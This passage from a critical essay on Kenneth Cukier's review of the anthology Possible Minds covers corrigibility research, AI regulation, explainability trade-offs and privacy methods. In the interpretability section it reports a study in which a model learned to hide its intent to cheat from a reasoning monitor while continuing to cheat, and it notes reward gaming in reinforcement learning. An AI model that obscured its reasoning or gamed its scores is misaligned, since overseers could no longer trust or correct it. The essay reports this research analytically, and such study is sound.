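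Earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without having seen the plan. A simulated player working alone needed about 200 building actions and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player needed 158 and they finished 80%. When a real player removed one block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Participants rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But the study tested helpfulness, and no one had to switch off an assistant that had reason to resist. Laidlaw and colleagues also acknowledge that developers train general AI assistants mainly on human ratings of their answers, and that few researchers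 study assistance games as an alternative.

One reason is that these games are very hard to solve computationally. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the human and assistant together achieve at least about 63% of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Their guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, and it does not cover preferences that change in response to the assistant's actions.

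Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a special class of games that a robot can solve exactly in one step. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. An ordinary robot interprets the person's moves as if she were working alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, it will build that shape whatever she does. A robot that expects her to choose moves to inform it does not get stuck this way.

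Other researchers have stopped relying on uncertainty about preferences. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obeying a shutdown order above the machine's task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference about how long they run.

None of this is directly about the AI that people use now. The original off-switch proof is about agents that maximize expected utility, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility.

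### Dennett's license for operators

Dennett is more concerned with the people who use AI. He wants AI systems to remain tools and thinks the main danger of present systems is that people will mistake them for something more. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019), which *WIRED* adapted from his chapter, he observes that people are starting to make life-or-death decisions largely on the advice of systems whose workings nobody can follow in practice. He proposes licensing and bonding the operators of these systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. A bond is a financial guarantee, usually from an insurer or similar company, that pays out if the operator causes harm.

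Dennett writes that pressure from insurers could then oblige makers to search hard for weaknesses in their products and reveal them. He does not explain how, but an insurer that has to pay for an operator's mistakes will want to know where the system is unreliable. If the maker cannot say, the insurer will charge more or refuse cover, and the maker will lose customers. Dennett would also impose heavy penalties on manufacturers who "overlook" flaws, and he expects that they will have to publish long lists of questions their systems cannot responsibly answer.

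To get a license, an operator would have to pass an inverted Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Dennett's version tests the judge instead of the machine, and the judge gets a license to operate a system only after showing the ability to spot its weaknesses and gaps. Dennett expects the training to be demanding because people have an almost overpowering urge to attribute human thought to anything that seems intelligent. He thinks even skilled operators would sometimes "befriend" their tools.

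An examiner can mark such a test only if somebody already knows the system's flaws, and a new version of the software may have different flaws. The idea also suits a radiologist better than the hundreds of millions of people who use a chatbot at home.

Cukier quotes Dennett's licensing proposal accurately but changes the test, making it much stricter about products and laxer about users. In his version, a system cannot go into production until a person who is highly trained in AI can spot its flaws. Suppose a radiologist cannot find the weak points of a program that reads scans. Dennett would refuse her a license, but a colleague who passed the test could use the program. Under Cukier's rule, no hospital could use it until an expert had found the flaws, and after that anyone could, including people who know nothing about them.

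### The "algorithm commissar" and current law

This change matters because Cukier goes on to warn that regulation could go too far if an "algorithm commissar" had to approve every line of a company's code. In Dennett's scheme, an official examines the operators, and insurers put pressure on the makers, but nobody approves code. Even Cukier's version requires only that an expert find the flaws.

Cukier is right to ask, though, whether YouTube's recommendations need the same inspections as self-driving cars. A car can kill someone in a second, while a bad recommendation usually does little harm. Recommendations also affect what people see and hear, so requiring government approval in advance would come close to censorship.

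However, small effects add up across a very large audience. Neth mentions Russell's worry that systems built to maximize engagement have an incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. If Russell is right, recommendation software is a poor example of harmless AI. But a government can regulate it without approving any code, and the European Union already does.

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube. They must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer an option that does not rely on profiling the user. They must also assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society, and pay for an independent audit every year. The rules for cars are stricter, since an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU. European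 law thus draws roughly the distinction Cukier wanted, although it also regulates YouTube.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in the electricity supply, which could include Cukier's power-grid AI. Makers must manage risks, keep technical records, tell customers about a system's limitations, and design it so that a human overseer can interpret and override its output and stop the system. For most of the listed uses, makers check their own compliance. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

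The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The overseer in the Act resembles Dennett's operator, and the Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it requires no license, bond or examination, so an employer can decide for itself whether the overseer is competent. The closest thing to Dennett's license is in transport, where California, for example, requires companies to get a permit before they test or deploy driverless cars on public roads. The permit goes to a company, however, and is not a test of whether any individual can spot the system's weaknesses.

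### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Cukier framed the choice between caution and speed as a problem for regulators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that AI companies slow down by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

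These limits, unlike Cukier's commissar, would apply to a model's general ability, whatever its use. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), they could be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number means a better model. Companies can calculate perplexity without first agreeing on which products are dangerous. But it doesn't directly measure whether the safeguards are adequate, so somebody would still have to judge that. A company that stopped at a limit would also fall behind any rival that didn't.

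A limit on perplexity alone would also leave companies free to improve their models through more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its performance on tasks. Models have learned to game their scores in this kind of training, so the limit could make one safety problem worse while slowing progress in another area.

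## Explainability, privacy and Cukier's verdict

Cukier's main complaint about *Possible Minds* is that many of its contributors treat transparency as good in itself, and that none "grapples with the notion that transparency might create inefficiency". He thinks the least transparent systems also perform best.

### Pearl, Dyson and the unknowable machine

Cukier cites two contributors to show how hard these systems are to understand. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, writes that deep learning usually gives the right result, but when it doesn't, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". The historian of computing George Dyson writes that any system simple enough to understand will be too simple to behave intelligently. Cukier proposes calling this "Dyson's Law" and says that so far the math supports it.

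The law already had a name in Dyson (2019), where *The Third Law* lists it after two older laws, from the cybernetician Ross Ashby and the mathematician John von Neumann. Dyson described an earlier version as a paradox in his history of computing, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes*. He gives no mathematical proof of the law. It is also about understanding a whole system, and people often need to understand much less. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but investigators can usually find out why one crashed.

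Cukier leaves out Dyson's point that people can build something without understanding it, which Dyson calls the loophole in the law. Dyson concludes that provably "good" AI is a myth and that our relationship with true AI will always be "a matter of faith, not proof". Cukier ends up close to this view when he asks whether people must again trust a higher power that they cannot question. But he has already recommended Russell's provably beneficial AI, without mentioning that Dyson, one of his two sources, thinks it impossible.

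Cukier also applies the term "black box" to biased data that leads to unfair decisions about loans, jobs or prison sentences. The term normally means a system whose inner workings nobody can see or follow, which is what worries him. He thinks an inspector could begin to fix the biased data, but that the unknowability of AI is a deeper problem. The distinction is useful, but a reader who knows the usual meaning will think he is calling the black box problem easy.

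Cukier's claim that no contributor weighs the downsides of transparency is wrong about Pearl. Pearl's chapter appears in a draft of the anthology under its working title, which Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025) reproduces from files that a US House committee released. He considers the argument that people don't understand their own brains either and manage well enough, and writes "I buy this argument to some extent". He then compares Babylonian and Greek astronomy. The Babylonians' black-box predictions were far more accurate than the Greeks'. The Greeks had wild models of the heavens, with tubes of fire and a hemispherical Earth on a turtle's back, but Pearl credits this habit of building models with leading Eratosthenes to calculate the size of the Earth.

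Pearl accepts that opacity can bring accuracy, but thinks problems arise when someone asks a new kind of question or conditions change. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) later compared fitting data with interpreting it on expediency, transparency and explainability, and argued for a balance between the two approaches.

### The example of 100 patients

Cukier's own case rests on a hypothetical test for a fatal condition. Doctors diagnose 90% of patients correctly without an AI system and 91% with it, so the system reduces wrong diagnoses among 100 patients from ten to nine. He asks whether we would condemn one person in a hundred to death just because we couldn't have explained how the system saved him or her. He concedes that the other nine might feel that "an inscrutable golem" had misdiagnosed them.

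This assumes that every wrong diagnosis kills and every correct one saves a life. But a wrong diagnosis may be a false alarm, which frightens a healthy person and may lead to needless treatment but seldom kills. And a correct diagnosis saves nobody if the disease is fatal even with treatment. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how many sick people a test finds. If five patients in a hundred have the disease, a test that comes back negative for everyone is 95% accurate but misses all five.

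The net gain of one patient may also include patients who were made worse off. The system might correct one of the doctors' ten mistakes and add none of its own, or it might correct six and add five. Both give 91 correct diagnoses, but in the second case five people would have been better off without the system, and they would have a strong claim to know what happened.

The bigger problem is that Cukier compares AI with no AI. To show that explanation costs accuracy, he needs a third option:

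- Doctors alone: 90 correct
- Doctors with an opaque system: 91 correct
- Doctors with an explainable system: x correct

Requiring an explanation then reduces the number of correct diagnoses per hundred patients by 91 − x. If x is 90.5, the loss is one correct diagnosis per two hundred patients, and people can argue about whether to accept it. There is no loss if x is 91. x could even exceed 91, because a doctor who sees the system's reasons may notice when they are bad. For example, if an explainable system makes ten mistakes per hundred patients and the doctor catches two without adding any, x is 92. Cukier gives no value for x, so his example shows only that a system can be worth using even if nobody understands it.

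### Whether explanation costs accuracy

Cukier's belief in the trade-off was conventional. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* had already described "a tension between AI capability and AI transparency", though it allowed for exceptions.

A month before Cukier's essay appeared, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy must be sacrificed for interpretability, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that when data form a table of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and whose workings are secret. Rudin's alternative is a simple rule that is about as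 accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else.

Rudin thinks such models are common because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Explanations can also improve accuracy. She mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in some images, which describes the equipment, not the patient. Engineers who can see a mistake like this can correct it.

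Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy showed in *Enforcing Interpretability and Its Statistical Impacts* (2020) that, in theory, allowing only simple models can either raise or lower accuracy. A trained model can go wrong because even the best model of its kind is too crude, or because limited data led the training to pick a poor one. Allowing only simple models can increase the first kind of error but tends to reduce the second. Simple models therefore have the best chance of being more accurate when data are scarce and the pattern is not very complicated.

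Later experiments provide good support for Rudin's case on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of interpretable model with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets, in 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Her case is weaker for written language. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Atrey and colleagues predicted star ratings from the text of reviews and found that performance generally rose as interpretability fell, with some exceptions. Nobody has built a small, readable model that can do what a modern language model does. Cukier's trade-off is therefore real for some tasks and mostly absent for others, and a medical test could be either kind of task.

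### Looking inside large models

Cukier writes that it is "impossible to say how a deep-learning machine obtained its result", which is no longer quite true. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. To check this, they replaced it with a representation of California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

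The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Tracing a short prompt could take hours of work. The method explains particular answers, and nobody has a complete account of how any leading model works.

Pearl had worried that people would not be able to hold a meaningful conversation with robots if they were all as opaque as the Go program AlphaGo. People now talk to opaque machines regularly, but they can't rely on the machines' explanations of how they reach their answers. When the Anthropic researchers had the model add 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

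Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something easier to inspect. But developers can easily make this reasoning less informative through training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

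Cukier's trade-off leaves out this problem. He assumes that getting an explanation may mean giving something up, but that the explanation will be true. A company that rewards its models for giving acceptable reasons may get them and know less than before about what the models are doing.

### Judging a system by its results

If explanations are sometimes expensive and sometimes false, it may be better to check how well a system works. The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they often have to rely on evidence that a treatment works without fully knowing why.

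A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women measured the benefit of AI without anyone having to explain the network's weights. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. That is about seven more detected per 100 women with cancer, without more false alarms.

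The trial also counted missed cancers and false alarms separately, a distinction that Cukier's example blurs. It did not show that AI saved lives. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pearl's worry also still applies, because a good result on today's scanners does not guarantee one on next year's. Hospitals would have to keep checking the AI's performance.

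The MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland, one of the book's contributors, proposes a similar check, though Cukier does not mention it. In the draft at Epstein Exposed, Pentland writes that people should watch what an AI "eats and what it does". He wants organizations to record each decision and the data that goes into it, so that others can look for discrimination. This would work even for a system that nobody can explain, but it would catch a rare failure only after it had happened.

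Crooked Timber (2026) offers a more practical definition of opacity than Cukier's "fundamental unknowability". A system is opaque when the person responsible cannot follow the steps from input to output in time for this to be useful. The benefit of the output must then be weighed against the effort of checking it, whether it comes from a machine or a human mind. This definition suits the mammogram example better than Cukier's, since a hospital can decide how much checking is worthwhile.

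### Privacy against accuracy

Cukier also complains that the book barely discusses how to weigh privacy against efficiency and accuracy. He thinks society might want to reconsider privacy rules if they made medical diagnosis less accurate.

The contributors do discuss surveillance. Rodney Brooks describes companies that infer things about people from their searches, payments and movements, then profit from what they learn without people's knowing permission. Dennett recalls a friend's observation that credit cards let governments and companies track people's habits. Pinker thinks warnings of a surveillance state are overdone, and *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* accuses him of caricaturing the people who give them by claiming they consider only the most extreme outcomes. But this discussion is about the harm others can do with personal data, and Cukier is asking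 what patients lose if a hospital cannot use it. His complaint is fair, and few people raised this point as directly in 2019.

Cukier quotes Pentland calling machine learning "dead simple stupid" because it works by brute force, but he overlooks what Pentland says next in his chapter, that a system with built-in knowledge of physics or human behavior would need far less data. If Pentland is right, better design could ease the conflict without any change in the law.

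Engineers have also eased the privacy problem with federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model's weights. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Patients with COVID-19* (2021), Dayan and colleagues used this method with records from twenty institutions to predict how much oxygen patients would need. On a standard measure, the shared model did 16% better on average than models that each institution had trained alone. The updates can still reveal some information about the patients.

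Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise during training. A training method M has this property if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The smaller the number ε, the less anyone can learn about whether a given person's records were in the data. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which usually reduces accuracy. When Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained this way, in September 2025, it said such methods gave results comparable to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Cukier's trade-off remains, but it is less severe than a choice between using medical records and withholding them.

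### "A fascinating map" and two contradictory thoughts

Cukier judges the book favorably despite these gaps. He calls it "a fascinating map of AI's likely future" and says its essays show respect for the human mind and humility about its limits. Brockman quotes both compliments on the book's web page but leaves out the complaints.

Cukier's evidence for humility is the physicist Frank Wilczek's line that human brains are "far from optimal" as platforms for intelligence. Wilczek wrote it after listing machines' advantages, including speed and never getting tired. He then lists five advantages of brains, such as repairing themselves, and predicts that engineers will eventually match them. He concludes that the machines' advantages look permanent and the brain's look temporary, a much bolder view than Cukier's use of the line suggests.

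Cukier ends by calling AI both good and bad, "the savior of civilization and the destroyer of worlds". He adds that the mark of genius is to carry two contradictory thoughts at once. This resembles a line from F. Scott Fitzgerald's essay *The Crack-Up* (1936), but Fitzgerald's test of a first-rate intelligence also required a person to "still retain the ability to function". Cukier leaves out this second requirement, which is the one that matters to a government deciding what to allow.

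The two thoughts aren't really contradictory either. A technology can cure some people and harm others, and it can have some chance of saving civilization and some chance of destroying it. It is harder to say how likely each outcome is and what to do about it. Cukier does take positions earlier, for basic safeguards and against spending heavily on a runaway AGI. But on explainability he asks whether we would let a patient die for lack of an explanation, gives the other side, and moves on, and his ending also refuses to choose.

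### Other reviews and what Cukier leaves out

Kelsey Piper was less comfortable when she reviewed the book for *Vox* together with Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019) reprints her opening, in which she was "intrigued, fascinated, and alarmed in turn". According to the passages in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*, she found that the experts agreed on which questions were critical but on almost nothing else, including basic definitions. Their estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 20 years to two centuries. At best, she wrote, they were like "blind men grasping at the same elephant", and at worst they were failing to treat their own disagreement as a warning.

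Piper's reading of the uncertainty about AGI is better than Cukier's. Cukier notes that experts disagree about whether AGI is possible, but he treats this mainly as a reason not to spend much on preventing disaster. Piper treats the uncertainty itself as a cause for concern.

In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, the philosopher Evan Selinger says there are more thoughtful analyses of AI than Brockman's book. His main objection is that Brockman did not make political economy a priority. The last chapter goes to Stephen Wolfram, the head of a software company, who expects that people will mostly just go along with what AIs suggest. Selinger writes that big technology companies would love that, because people would not ask who benefits from the suggestions.

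Cukier could have made the same criticism, but his own essay barely mentions corporate power, apart from a remark that companies and countries are "vacuuming up" personal data. He quotes Hillis on ants at a picnic but leaves out the main argument of Hillis's chapter, that corporations and nation states are already superintelligences of a kind, with goals that may not match those of the people who created them. He doesn't discuss jobs, though he had written about AI's economic effects for the Chatham House report a year earlier. He also says nothing about war, which is surprising in a magazine of international relations. Brockman's introduction to Russell's chapter even mentions Russell's concern that small, lethal drones could become weapons of mass destruction.

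### Cukier's later view in *Framers*

Cukier returned to the relationship between people and machines in *Framers* (2021), which he wrote with Mayer-Schönberger and the decision scientist Francis de Véricourt. They argue that people understand the world through mental models, or frames, which let them reason about causes and imagine how things might have gone differently. In their view, a computer can calculate very well within a frame but cannot come up with a new one, so people still have to choose the frame.

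This is close to Pearl's position in *Possible Minds*, but it differs in emphasis from the 2019 essay, where Cukier wrote that the most advanced AI technologies "do not merely assist human knowledge; they surpass it". He had since become more confident about what people would still do better, without becoming more afraid of AI or less interested in using it. That confidence has held up poorly in one respect, because an AI that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem, after mathematicians had tried for generations, is hard to describe as only calculating within frames that people gave it.
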